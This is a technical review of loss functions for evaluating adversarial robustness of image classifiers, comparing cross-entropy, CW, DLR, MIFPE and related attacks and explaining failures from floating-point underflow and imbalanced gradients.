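In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023), Yu and Xu plotted the gap between the largest and second-largest logits on this network. The gaps reach about 25,000, compared with at most 10 on a network trained with TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training. Dividing a gap of 20,000 by 10 still leaves 2,000, and dividing it by 100 leaves 200. Only dividing by 1,000 brings it down to 20.

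The table shows Croce and Hein's results on the full test set. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts.

| Attack | Step size | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | $\epsilon/10$ | 78.94% | 40.37% | 57.45% |
| PGD | $\epsilon/4$ | 78.94% | 40.28% | 51.99% |
| PGD | $2\epsilon$ | 78.94% | 42.30% | 44.62% |
| PGD with momentum | $\epsilon/10$ | 78.94% | 40.36% | 56.19% |
| PGD with momentum | $\epsilon/4$ | 78.94% | 40.21% | 50.03% |
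| PGD with momentum | $2\epsilon$ | 78.94% | 40.56% | 44.45% |
| APGD | automatic | 78.94% | about 40.0% | 44.50% |

Cross-entropy gives the same figure in every row because the step size has no effect when the gradient is zero. The attacks still broke 2.36% of the images. The network may have misclassified some of these at a random starting point, before the attack took any steps, and others may have had leads small enough to leave a usable gradient.

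Both margin losses avoid the softmax, which was enough to prevent the failure. DLR's scale invariance brought no further benefit, since APGD leaves robust accuracy about 4.5 points higher with DLR than with the CW loss. APGD with the CW loss also lowers robust accuracy slightly more than the full AutoAttack, which leaves it at 40.22%.

DLR also depends far more on the step size, and does best with the largest steps, $2\epsilon$. Croce and Hein liken PGD with such large steps to an informed random search, and suspect that it works best where a defence has made the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient steps. The CW loss does well with small steps, so the logit margin provides a good direction on this network. DLR differs from the CW loss only in its denominator, so the denominator must cause the difficulty.

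Croce and Hein write that the CW loss is never better than DLR by more than 5 points, but this compares the best attack found for each loss. With plain PGD at a step size of $\epsilon/10$, the CW loss is 17 points better than DLR here.

### Other networks with the same pattern

The next table adds four networks on which cross-entropy is much weaker than both margin losses. All attacks are APGD with five restarts. The two networks by Pang and colleagues come from a 2020 paper that replaces the usual softmax cross-entropy in training.

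| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.30% | 78.94% | about 40.0% | 44.50% | 40.22% |
| Atzmon, MNIST | 99.35% | 98.79% | about 92.9% | 94.54% | 90.85% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10, no adversarial training | 93.52% | 85.58% | about 0.1% | 0.49% | 0.00% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.91% | about 44.1% | 44.56% | 43.48% |
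| Taghanaki, MNIST | 98.86% | 23.83% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The Pang network without adversarial training is the most extreme case. An evaluator who relied on cross-entropy would report a robust accuracy of 85.58%, but both margin losses break nearly every image, and the differences between them are too small to matter. Cross-entropy fails only partly on the Taghanaki network, where it breaks about three quarters of the images and restarts lower the robust accuracy from 30.50% to 23.83%.

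Croce and Hein ran the rescaling test only on the Atzmon CIFAR-10 network. Large logits may also explain the other cases, but a low score with a margin loss doesn't prove it, because removing the softmax from the loss also changes how the attack weights the classes.

Similar effects occur in text classification. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that lowering a language model's softmax temperature at test time, which is equivalent to scaling up its logits, interferes with an attack's search. The model becomes extremely confident but no more robust. The paper warns that developers can easily create an illusion of robustness by accident when designing an adversarial training scheme.

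### How the gradient disappears in two stages

The cross-entropy gradient has one term per class, with weight $p_y - 1$ on the true class and $p_i$ on each wrong class $i$. In exact arithmetic, $1 - p_y$ and the sum of the wrong-class weights are equal. On a computer they can differ, because floating-point numbers are much denser near 0 than near 1. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can store $10^{-30}$, but not $1 - 10^{-30}$, which it rounds to 1.

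If $\Delta$ is the lead of the true class over the runner-up and we ignore all other classes, the true class has probability $1/(1 + e^{-\Delta})$. When $\Delta$ exceeds $24 \ln 2 \approx 16.6$, $e^{-\Delta}$ falls below $2^{-24}$ and the denominator rounds to 1. The computed $p_y$ is then exactly 1, so the term for the true class becomes zero, while the runner-up keeps its tiny weight.

A sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so the attack continues, possibly in the wrong direction. Suppose increasing a pixel's value raises the true-class logit at rate 0.3 and the runner-up logit at rate 0.1. The attack should lower this value, because raising it widens the true class's lead. But the computed gradient is positive when the true-class term is missing, so the attack raises the value.

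In the second stage, the runner-up's weight also rounds to zero. The smallest positive number in single precision is $2^{-149}$, which corresponds to a lead of $149 \ln 2 \approx 103.3$. Yu and Xu give the same threshold, 103.28. Some hardware treats the smallest single-precision numbers as zero, which lowers the threshold to about 87. Above the threshold, every entry of the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it is.

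In the earlier example with logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, the largest logit leads by 2, and rounding is harmless. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the lead to 20, which is in the first stage, and multiplying them by 100 raises it to 200, which is in the second. Most images on the Atzmon network are far into the second stage.

Whether the first stage causes errors depends on the software. Yu and Xu write the gradient with the largest logit subtracted from all the others:

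$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

for a correctly classified image. A program that computes the gradient in this form keeps the true class in every surviving term, and its direction stays correct until the second stage. A program that computes $p_y - 1$ separately loses it.

Higher precision raises the thresholds but doesn't remove them. In double precision, the second stage begins at a lead of 744.44, still far below most leads on the Atzmon network. In half precision, it begins at 16.64. This equals the first threshold for single precision because the smallest positive number in half precision is also $2^{-24}$. The CW loss needs no exponentials, and single precision can easily represent a difference of 25,000.

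### Relative gradient error and MIFPE

Yu and Xu argue that rounding weakens cross-entropy even below these thresholds. They study the relative error of the gradient, which is the size of the rounding error divided by the size of the correct value. They vary this error by multiplying the logits by $T/\Delta$, which sets the lead to a chosen value $T$. For two classes in half precision, the relative error is 100% when $T$ exceeds the underflow threshold. It is smallest near $T = 1$ and rises again as $T$ approaches 0.

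They then attacked the TRADES network with PGD, holding the lead at a fixed $T$ in every step. Robust accuracy followed a similar curve to the relative error, with the strongest attacks near $T = 1$. This led them to the MIFPE loss, whose name stands for "minimising the impact of floating-point errors":

$$\mathrm{MIFPE}(z, y) = \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{T}{\Delta}\, z,\; y\right), \qquad \Delta = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}, \quad T \approx 1$$

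MIFPE recomputes $\Delta$ for each image at each step, but treats it as a constant when it computes the gradient. DLR differentiates its denominator as well as its numerator. If DLR treated its denominator as a constant, its gradient would have the same direction as the CW gradient.

Yu and Xu compared the losses using 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a decreasing step size. On the Atzmon CIFAR-10 network, they found robust accuracies of 79.12% with cross-entropy, 40.07% with the CW loss, 45.10% with DLR and 40.06% with MIFPE. Rescaling therefore made cross-entropy as effective as the CW loss, to within one image in 10,000. GAMA-PGD, which uses a margin between probabilities, left robust accuracy at 79.69%, so a margin does not protect an attack against large logits if it is computed after the softmax.

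MIFPE strengthens even the single-step fast gradient sign method, which reduces accuracy to 79.83% with cross-entropy and 49.76% with MIFPE. Yu and Xu attribute these two figures to the TRADES network in their caption, but the other results beside them match the Atzmon network.

MIFPE also gives the lowest robust accuracy of the four losses on every other network in their main comparison. On the other 18 CIFAR-10 networks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, robust accuracy is 0.4 to 2.2 points lower with MIFPE than with the CW loss, and 1.1 points lower on average.

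Rounding probably doesn't explain this second result. On the TRADES network, where no lead exceeds 10, single-precision rounding changes the weight on the true class by less than 0.1%. An error this small can reverse a pixel's step only where the gradient is almost zero. Yu and Xu also ran PGD on this network in half, single and double precision and found nearly the same robust accuracy each time. They conclude that higher precision is not a practical remedy, but double precision should have removed most of the problem if rounding were its main cause.

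The better explanation is that $T$ also changes the weights on the classes. Multiplying the logits by $T/\Delta$ amounts to choosing a softmax temperature for each image. For logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and $T = 1$, the scaled logits are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the weights are about −0.369 on the true class and 0.232, 0.085 and 0.052 on the others. The third and fourth classes together get more than a third of the weight on the wrong classes, compared with about 16% under ordinary cross-entropy. As the runner-up's logit approaches the true class's, $\Delta$ shrinks and the scaled gaps to the other classes grow. For logits of 5, 4.9, 1 and 0, the scaled logits are 50, 49, 10 and 0, so almost all the weight on the wrong classes goes to the runner-up. MIFPE therefore spreads the weight over several wrong classes at first and concentrates it on the runner-up later, much like the PM loss.

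Cross-entropy can also do badly on networks with small logits, where underflow is impossible. Another network by Pang and colleagues uses hypersphere embedding, which normalises the features and weights of the last layer. Its top logit leads by less than 1, so cross-entropy gives similar weights to many wrong classes. Yu and Xu measured its robust accuracy as 61.43% with cross-entropy, 55.35% with the CW loss and 53.85% with MIFPE.

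Yu and Xu ran a further experiment meant to show that the CW loss and DLR are weaker because they leave out most of the logits. They enlarged the logits until only a chosen number of classes had probabilities above zero, and found that the attack improved as more classes were included. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of classes, because including fewer classes required a larger multiplier, which also changes the proportions among the remaining classes and can push the lead past 16.6.

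*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends the analysis to targeted attacks and to images the network already misclassifies. It proposes T-MIFPE, which replaces the value near 1 with a scaling factor derived from the error analysis.

### Two other ways to normalise the output

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, remove the scale by using angles. The last layer of a classifier computes each logit from a feature vector $h$, a weight vector $W_k$ and a constant $b_k$:

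$$z_k = \|W_k\| \, \|h\| \cos\theta_k + b_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors. Their attack, SI-PGD, keeps only the cosines and maximises

$$-\log \mathrm{softmax}(s \cos\theta)_y, \qquad s = 15$$

Multiplying all logits by a constant does not change the angles. Every cosine lies between −1 and 1, so no lead can exceed $2s = 30$, which rules out the second stage of the numerical failure.

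However, the network does not always predict the class with the highest cosine. Suppose the feature vector has length 1 and both constants are 0. A class with a weight vector of length 2 and a cosine of 0.5 has a logit of 1, while one with a weight vector of length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 has a logit of 0.8. The network predicts the first class, although the second has the higher cosine. SI-PGD can therefore favour a point where another class has a higher cosine than the true class but the network still predicts the true class.

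Xu and colleagues multiplied the logits of a TRADES network by factors from $10^{-3}$ to $10^3$. Its robust accuracy changed substantially under ordinary PGD but stayed stable under SI-PGD. On seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks without this rescaling, robust accuracy under 20 steps of SI-PGD was on average 2.9 points lower than with cross-entropy, but only 0.5 points lower than with the CW loss.

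That small advantage is not consistent. On one network trained with single-step attacks, the CW loss gave 50.47% and SI-PGD 51.89%. Xu and colleagues also trained 16 CIFAR networks with a cosine term in the training loss, and the CW loss was stronger on 13 of them. They included no network like Atzmon's, whose logits are extremely large without rescaling, so they tested the failure that motivated the attack only through artificial rescaling.

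The Jitter loss from *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* divides the logits by their largest absolute value:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\alpha \, \frac{z}{\max_i |z_i|}\right), \qquad \alpha = 10$$

Jitter then maximises the Euclidean distance between $\hat{p}$ and the correct answer, a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. It adds random noise to $\hat{p}$ to steer the attack towards a wider range of wrong classes. After the first success, it divides the distance by the size of the input change, which favours smaller changes.

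The normalisation removes the effect of scale, but the result is no longer invariant to shifts. Logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 10, 6, 2 and 0, so the largest leads the second largest by 4. Adding 95 to each original logit leaves the probabilities and decisions unchanged, but reduces the lead after normalisation to only 0.2.

With 100 steps of APGD, Jitter gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, the CW loss and DLR on all 19 CIFAR-10 networks in the paper. On 18 of them, it beat the second-best loss by at most 2.3 points. The comparison slightly favours Jitter, because its noise was tuned for each network on 100 images.

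One of these networks, by Mustafa and colleagues, has large logits. Its robust accuracy was 19.12% with cross-entropy, 0.10% with the CW loss, 0.05% with DLR and 0.02% with Jitter. The CW result contradicts the same paper's statement that exceptionally large logits can make the CW loss fail severely. Croce and Hein tested a network from Mustafa and colleagues' paper and measured robust accuracy between 4.4% and 4.8% with all three standard losses, so the two evaluations probably used different versions of the network.

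### Does rescaled cross-entropy replace the margin loss?

On the Atzmon network, rescaled cross-entropy and the CW loss avoid numerical failure equally well. The CW loss is simpler because it has no scaling factor to choose. On ordinary networks, MIFPE is usually stronger, so it is a good candidate for the main attack. It is not reliable enough to be the only one, since it did worse than the CW loss on the ImageNet hybrid that Xie and colleagues tested.

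The value of the MIFPE loss is also a poor measure of an attack's progress. With two classes and $T = 1$, it is $\log(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.31$ for every correctly classified image, whether the lead is 10,000 or 0.01. With more classes, it can fall as the attack advances. If the first class is the true one, the loss is about 0.46 for logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but 0.31 for logits of 5, 4.9, 1 and 0, although the second image is much closer to an error. This doesn't affect plain PGD, which uses only the gradient. APGD also compares loss values, so in principle it should track the logit margin instead, but APGD with MIFPE still did well on most of the networks Xie and colleagues tested.

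Rescaling helped most on Jin and Rinard's CIFAR-10 network, which has logits close to zero rather than very large ones. Its highest probability for any image is below 0.51. Cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 52.34%. Jitter's normalisation alone lowered this to 18.29%, and the full Jitter loss lowered it to 7.54%. The CW loss left 47.78% and DLR left 21.33%. Underflow cannot explain the CW loss's poor result, because the logits are small and the loss doesn't use the softmax.

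## Networks on which CW fails and DLR does better

On five of the 43 networks in Croce and Hein's comparison, all for CIFAR-10, APGD gives a robust accuracy about 3 to 27 points lower with DLR than with the CW loss. These differences are large enough to give DLR the lower average robust accuracy over all 43 networks, even though the CW loss gives lower robust accuracy on the Atzmon network, which has very large logits, and slightly lower on most ordinary adversarially trained networks.

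### The five networks

All five networks come from variants of adversarial training. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe how these methods work:

- Feature scattering, by Zhang and Wang (2019), computes the training perturbations from the network's internal features. It then trains with label smoothing, which lowers the target probability of the true class and spreads the rest over the other classes.
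- Adversarial interpolation, by Zhang and Xu (2020), generates perturbed images through an interpolation scheme and pairs them with altered labels.
- Bilateral training, by Wang and Zhang (2019), perturbs the images with PGD and also perturbs the labels. Croce and Hein tested two such networks.
- Sensible training, by Kim and Wang (2020), stops perturbing a training image once its loss reaches a threshold, for example when the probability of the true class has fallen to 0.7.

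The table gives Croce and Hein's results. The three middle columns refer to APGD with five restarts.

| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 62.03% | about 51.6% | 48.96% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 69.36% | about 64.4% | 49.40% | 36.45% |
| Sensible | 91.51% | 54.80% | about 53.0% | 48.41% | 34.22% |
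| Bilateral, first network | 92.80% | 57.19% | about 54.7% | 40.33% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral, second network | 92.82% | 67.77% | about 63.8% | 36.58% | 26.93% |

The original papers overestimated robust accuracy, reporting values between 57% and 69%. Attacking with the DLR loss removes much of the overestimate, but AutoAttack lowers the figures by another 10 to 14 points, mainly through attacks that target one wrong class at a time.

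Networks on which CW fails and DLR does better are rare. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) compared the losses on 25 robust networks, none of them among these five. With 100 steps of plain PGD, the CW loss gave a lower robust accuracy than DLR on all 25, usually by less than one percentage point.

On the second bilateral network, the CW loss does about 27 points worse than DLR when both are used with APGD. Croce and Hein write that the CW loss is "up to 21%" worse because they compare each loss's best result across APGD and all six versions of PGD. On this network, both best results come from plain PGD with a step size of $2\epsilon$, which gives 56.71% with the CW loss and 35.15% with DLR, a difference of 21.56 points. The gap is wider with APGD because APGD is about 7 points weaker than this version of PGD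 with the CW loss, but only 1.4 points weaker with DLR.

### Why very large steps work

A step size of $2\epsilon$ is normally a poor choice. With the CW loss, plain PGD does 0.7 to 3.3 points worse at $2\epsilon$ than at $\epsilon/4$ on 16 of the 17 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks discussed earlier. But on the five networks here, $2\epsilon$ is the best of the three step sizes with every loss, and plain PGD with this step size also beats APGD. The next table compares $2\epsilon$ with the smallest step size.

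| Network | CW, $\epsilon/10$ | DLR, $\epsilon/10$ | CW, $2\epsilon$ | DLR, $2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 55.98% | 55.69% | 48.59% | 46.57% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 67.00% | 59.16% | 57.87% | 46.72% |
| Sensible | 56.85% | 52.42% | 50.26% | 48.09% |
| Bilateral, first network | 59.93% | 61.40% | 52.56% | 38.23% |
| Bilateral, second network | 66.49% | 54.84% | 56.71% | 35.15% |

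A step of $2\epsilon$ crosses the whole range permitted for a pixel value, so after the projection every value with a non-zero gradient sits at one end of that range, determined only by the gradient's sign. Plain PGD therefore jumps from corner to corner of the permitted region, and its current position affects the next one only through the gradient. This means it may escape a local maximum that would trap an attack with small steps.

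Momentum interferes with these jumps because it carries part of each movement over into the next. Adding momentum to PGD with steps of $2\epsilon$ raises robust accuracy on all five networks with all three losses. APGD also starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, but it uses momentum and soon shortens the steps.

Croce and Hein suspected that these defences make the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient steps. The results fit that explanation, but they did not test it. The gradients must still carry useful information, because random sampling fails. Ma and colleagues drew 100,000 random points within the budget for each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed. They found no adversarial example on the feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and sensible networks, or on another bilateral network. However, they did not sample only the corners that PGD visits at $2\epsilon$.

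DLR's lead over the CW loss also depends on step size. At $\epsilon/10$, DLR matches the CW loss on the feature scattering network and is 1.5 points worse on the first bilateral network. At $2\epsilon$, it leads on these networks by 2 and 14 points, respectively. On the adversarial interpolation network and the second bilateral network, it has a large lead at both step sizes.

### Imbalanced gradients

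Ma and colleagues attribute the CW loss's failure on networks where DLR does better to an imbalance between logit gradients. When the gradient of one logit grows relative to that of another, the sign steps of a CW attack change. Scaling all the logits by a constant factor leaves those steps unchanged, so scale invariance doesn't explain DLR's advantage by itself.

The CW gradient is the sum of two terms. With $z_m$ for the logit of the runner-up,

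$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CW} = \nabla_x z_m + \nabla_x(-z_y)$$

The first term raises the runner-up's logit and the second lowers the true class's logit. At a pixel where the terms have opposite signs, the larger one determines the step. Ma and colleagues call the gradients imbalanced when one term dominates and leads the attack in a poor direction.

The paper's example has one input coordinate, two classes and a budget of 2 in either direction. At the starting point, moving right lowers the true class's logit quickly and the other logit slowly. The margin, which is the other logit minus the true class's, therefore rises to the right, and the attack goes to $+2$, where the classifier is still correct. The adversarial examples are on the left, in the direction that raises the other logit. The gradient gives the correct direction for a small step, but following it leads to the wrong end of the permitted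 range.

To measure imbalance on a real network, Ma and colleagues consider only the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs. They divide these pixels into a set $S_1$, where the runner-up term is larger, and a set $S_2$, where the true-class term is larger. For each set, they add up the absolute values of the CW gradient:

$$R_1 = \sum_{j \in S_1} \left|\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CW}}{\partial x_j}\right|, \qquad R_2 = \sum_{j \in S_2} \left|\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CW}}{\partial x_j}\right|, \qquad \mathrm{GIR} = \max\left(\frac{R_1}{R_2}, \frac{R_2}{R_1}\right)$$

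The gradient imbalance ratio (GIR) is 1 when the two terms' gradients are balanced. Suppose the gradient of the runner-up term is 0.4, −0.1, −0.2 and 0.3 at four pixels, and the gradient of the true-class term is −0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. The fourth pixel does not count because its two gradients have the same sign. The gradients at the first pixel sum to 0.3, which counts toward $R_1$. Those at the second and third pixels sum to 0.4 each, which counts toward $R_2$, so the GIR is $0.8/0.3 \approx 2.7$.

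On 1,000 test images, several defended networks had a much higher GIR than an undefended network or one with standard adversarial training. Ma and colleagues concede that the ratio doesn't predict how far an attack will overestimate robustness. It describes the gradient at one point, and the balance can change during the attack. A network trained with MART, another variant of adversarial training, had a higher GIR than the sensible network, but its robust accuracy under Ma and colleagues' strongest untargeted attack was also more than 11 points higher.

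Ma and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by running 20 steps of PGD separately on the cross-entropy loss, the full margin, the runner-up term alone and the true-class term alone. On the network with standard adversarial training, the single terms gave weaker attacks than the full margin, as expected. On the feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, sensible and bilateral networks, the runner-up term alone gave a stronger attack than the full margin, and cross-entropy performed almost the same as the true-class term alone. The true-class term thus interfered with the attack on these networks, which is the best evidence for the explanation.

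Ma and colleagues also tested label smoothing as a possible cause. It encourages a network to give all wrong classes the same probability, and they expect this to shrink the input gradients of those classes. They trained networks with label smoothing (parameter 0.5) and without it, and compared PGD with their own attack, margin decomposition (MD), on them.

| Training | PGD | MD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
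| Ordinary with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Standard adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Standard adversarial with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Smoothing raised the GIR and the robust accuracy under PGD, but it did not raise robust accuracy under MD. The experiment changed only the labels, so it is evidence that smoothing is a cause of overestimation. But the gap between PGD and MD is only 6.6 points on the adversarially trained network with smoothing, compared with 22 to 28 points on the feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral networks. Other parts of those three networks' training probably contribute to their larger gaps. Ma and colleagues suggest that the threshold in sensible training also makes the wrong classes more equal, but they did not test this separately.

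### The margin decomposition attack

MD first follows one term of the margin to find a better starting point and then maximises the full margin. One run has 100 steps:

1. The attack starts from a random point within the budget.
2. For about 20 steps, it follows a single term. Successive restarts alternate between raising the runner-up and lowering the true class.
3. For the remaining steps, it maximises the full CW loss.
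4. It keeps the point with the highest loss found in any restart.

In each of the two stages, the step size starts at $2\epsilon$ and falls to nearly zero along a cosine curve.

The next table gives Ma and colleagues' robust accuracies for untargeted attacks. ODI (Output Diversified Initialization) pushes the logits in random directions for its first two steps, then maximises the CW loss. The bilateral network differs from the two that Croce and Hein tested.

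| Network | CW | PGD on cross-entropy | ODI | DLR | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 69.56% | 69.35% | 44.89% | 51.82% | 42.16% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.12% | 73.05% | 50.85% | 52.87% | 45.07% |
| Sensible | 60.68% | 60.61% | 46.32% | 50.54% | 39.91% |
| Bilateral | 61.50% | 61.20% | 44.73% | 46.36% | 39.39% |

MD was the strongest of these attacks on all 17 networks in the study. On the four shown here, it gave a robust accuracy 7 to 11 points lower than DLR and 21 to 28 points lower than the CW attack.

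The CW figures exaggerate MD's advantage. On the feature scattering network, Ma and colleagues measured 69.56% accuracy under attack with the CW loss, whereas Croce and Hein measured 55.98% with small PGD steps and about 51.6% with APGD. Both papers report 89.98% accuracy without an attack, so they almost certainly used the same network. Ma and colleagues' CW baseline is also implausibly weak on JARN-AT1, a network whose training regularises its input gradients. The baseline left 50.15% accuracy, while ODI left 19.73% with the same loss. Compared with Croce and Hein's APGD results for the CW loss, MD's advantage shrinks to about 9, 19 and 13 points on the first three networks in the table.

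Part of the remaining advantage may come from the step size. Ma and colleagues ran PGD with a fixed step of $\epsilon/10$ but started each stage of MD at $2\epsilon$, and they found that larger initial steps made MD stronger. On the adversarial interpolation network, Croce and Hein reached 46.72% using DLR with constant steps of $2\epsilon$, within 1.7 points of MD. Ma and colleagues varied the length of the first stage from 5 to 50 steps but did not test zero, which would have shown what the step schedule achieves without the single terms.

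The order of the stages matters less than these gaps might suggest. On the adversarial interpolation network, robust accuracy was about 45.1% for the standard version, 45.7% without the second stage, and 47.1% with the two stages swapped.

Results with ODI suggest that the CW loss can find most of the missing adversarial examples without large steps if the attack starts from a suitable point. ODI uses the same number of restarts and steps as Croce and Hein's PGD attack on the CW loss, and the same step size of $\epsilon/10$, so the two attacks differ mainly in how they start. ODI lowers the robust accuracy from 55.98% to 44.89% on the feature scattering network, from 67.00% to 50.85% on the adversarial interpolation network and from 56.85% to 46.32% on the sensible network. The results come from two papers, whose implementation details may differ.

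Ordinary random restarts are far less effective. Ma and colleagues ran PGD on 1,000 images with 100 restarts of 400 steps each. Robust accuracy on the feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and sensible networks was only about 2 to 5 points lower than under a 40-step attack.

Gradient-free attacks can fail for the same reason. SPSA estimates a gradient from the network's outputs at randomly changed inputs, so it follows an imbalanced loss much as PGD does. Switching SPSA to MD's two-stage losses raised its success rate from 28.2% to 45.6% on the feature scattering network, from 24.8% to 40.3% on the adversarial interpolation network, and from 37.9% to 48.8% on the sensible network. Numerical rounding in the softmax, which made cross-entropy fail on the Atzmon network, therefore cannot be the main problem on these networks.

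Ma and colleagues conclude that the usual checks for obfuscated gradients cannot detect imbalance. One of these checks is whether a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, and SPSA did not beat PGD. Square Attack searches at random instead of estimating a gradient, and in Croce and Hein's results it leaves a lower robust accuracy than APGD with cross-entropy on three of the five networks (59.12% against 62.03% on the feature scattering network). The check can therefore work if the gradient-free attack does not follow the same misleading gradient.

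### What DLR's denominator could contribute

The DLR gradient may link imbalance to DLR's advantage, though neither paper makes this connection. Apart from a common factor, DLR weights the true class by $-(1-r)$, the runner-up by 1 and the third class by $-r$, where $r$ is the true class's lead over the runner-up divided by its lead over the third class. If training has made the wrong-class logits nearly equal, $r$ is close to 1, so DLR largely removes the true-class term, which misled the CW attack in Ma and colleagues' tests.

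Label smoothing could produce this situation. With ten classes and a smoothing parameter of 0.5, the usual formula gives a target probability of 0.55 for the true class and 0.05 for each other class. If a network matched these targets exactly, the nine wrong classes would be tied and $r$ would be 1.

Suppose the logits are 5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0, and the first class is the true one. Then $r$ is about 0.98. Raising one pixel's value lowers the true class's logit at rate 0.5 and the runner-up's at rate 0.2, and leaves the third class's unchanged. The CW gradient at this pixel is $-0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3$, so a CW attack raises the value. The weighted sum for DLR is about −0.19, so a DLR attack lowers it, as would an attack that maximized only the runner-up's logit. Once the runner-up has moved away from the other wrong classes, $r$ falls and the true class regains its weight. DLR would then resemble MD,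 which also moves from a single term to the full margin.

The two losses can also rank the same points differently. An attack might reach logits of 2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0 at one point and 5, 2, 0.4 and 0 at another, with the correct class first. The CW loss is higher at the first point (−1.5 against −3), where the network is less confident. The DLR loss is higher at the second (−0.65 against −0.94), where one wrong class stands out from the others. APGD returns to the point with the highest loss found so far whenever it shortens its steps, so the two losses can lead it to search different regions. Which region contains an adversarial example depends on the network.

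Croce and Hein's results with small PGD steps partly test whether DLR's weights are enough to correct the direction, because plain PGD uses only the gradient. If they are, DLR should also beat CW at a step size of $\epsilon/10$. It does so by 4 to 12 points on the adversarial interpolation network, the sensible network and the second bilateral network, but it has almost no advantage or does worse on the feature scattering network and the first bilateral network. The weights alone therefore cannot explain all five cases. No published experiment shows why DLR's advantage on the last two networks appears only with larger steps.

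Imbalance also doesn't guarantee that DLR will help. Ma and colleagues list six networks as susceptible to imbalance, including one trained with Ding and colleagues' max-margin adversarial training (MMA). Yet the CW loss and DLR perform almost equally on the MMA network in Croce and Hein's comparison. Antoniou and colleagues repeat the warning that imbalance may affect cross-entropy, the CW loss and DLR alike. The DLR formula supports this warning for small $r$, where its weights approach those of the CW loss.

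A better test would be to record $r$ during attacks on the five networks, then run the CW loss with the true-class weight reduced to $1-r$ and no third-class term. If this closed the gap to DLR, the reduced weight would be the cause. If it didn't, the third class or the scale of the logits would be a more likely explanation. Scale would matter only if it varies from image to image, so that a CW attack can raise its loss by shrinking all the logits. Whether this is possible on these networks is also untested.

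### Small logit margins after importance-weighted training

In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) examined the margins produced by training methods that give more weight to images near the decision boundary. GAIRAT assigns a higher weight to an image if PGD needs fewer steps to make the network misclassify it. MAIL bases the weight on the difference between probabilities. Kanai and colleagues also include MART and MMA in this group because both methods treat images that are near the boundary or already misclassified differently.

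On CIFAR-10 training images under attack, standard adversarial training gave a distribution of logit margins with two peaks, one near zero and one at large margins. The importance-weighted methods gave a single, sharper peak near zero. They reduced the margins of the easy images without enlarging those of the difficult ones.

A small margin matters because an attack has less distance to cover. Let $L_i$ be the fastest rate at which the logit of class $i$ can change per unit of $\ell_\infty$ distance. The decision is guaranteed to stay correct if

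$$z_y - z_m \ge \left(\max_i L_i + L_y\right)\epsilon$$

If every rate is at most 50 and the budget is 8/255, no logit can change by more than about 1.57, so a lead of 3.14 is safe. These rates are hard to compute, so Kanai and colleagues used the gradient norms at each image instead. The resulting threshold does not guarantee safety, because the gradient may be larger elsewhere within the budget. Most importance-weighted methods still had more images below the estimated threshold than standard adversarial training, consistent with their lower robustness. For a small residual network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.0% after standard adversarial training, 37.7% after GAIRAT, 39.6% after MAIL and 37.2% after MMA. Under PGD and APGD, however, most of these methods did better than standard adversarial training.

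Small margins could thus explain why a network is less robust than PGD suggests, but they don't explain DLR's advantage over the CW loss well. If the margins are small because all the logits are small, the CW attack takes the same sign steps as it would with larger logits. Kanai and colleagues did not test any of the five networks, so the size of those networks' margins is unknown. Results for two importance-weighted networks count against a direct link between small margins and DLR's advantage. The CW loss and DLR perform equally well on Croce and Hein's MMA network, and on a published GAIRAT network, Antoniou and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 60.40% with the CW loss and 60.59% with DLR. Cross-entropy left 66.67%, so it misses many errors that both margin losses find.

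## Attacking one wrong class at a time

Because the CW and DLR losses contain a maximum over the wrong classes, an attack that uses them pushes the input toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, even if another class would be easier to reach within the perturbation budget. An attack can instead aim at one wrong class for a whole run and then repeat the process with other classes. On most adversarially trained networks for colour images, this lowers the measured robust accuracy much more than replacing the CW loss with DLR does.

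### How the maximum can mislead an attack

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, show the problem on a linear classifier with three classes and one input coordinate. The numbers here are an original version of their example. Let $\delta$ be the change to the input, with a budget of 1 in either direction, and let $a$ and $b$ be the two wrong classes:

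$$z_a - z_y = -1.2 + \delta, \qquad z_b - z_y = -1.2 - 1.5\,\delta$$

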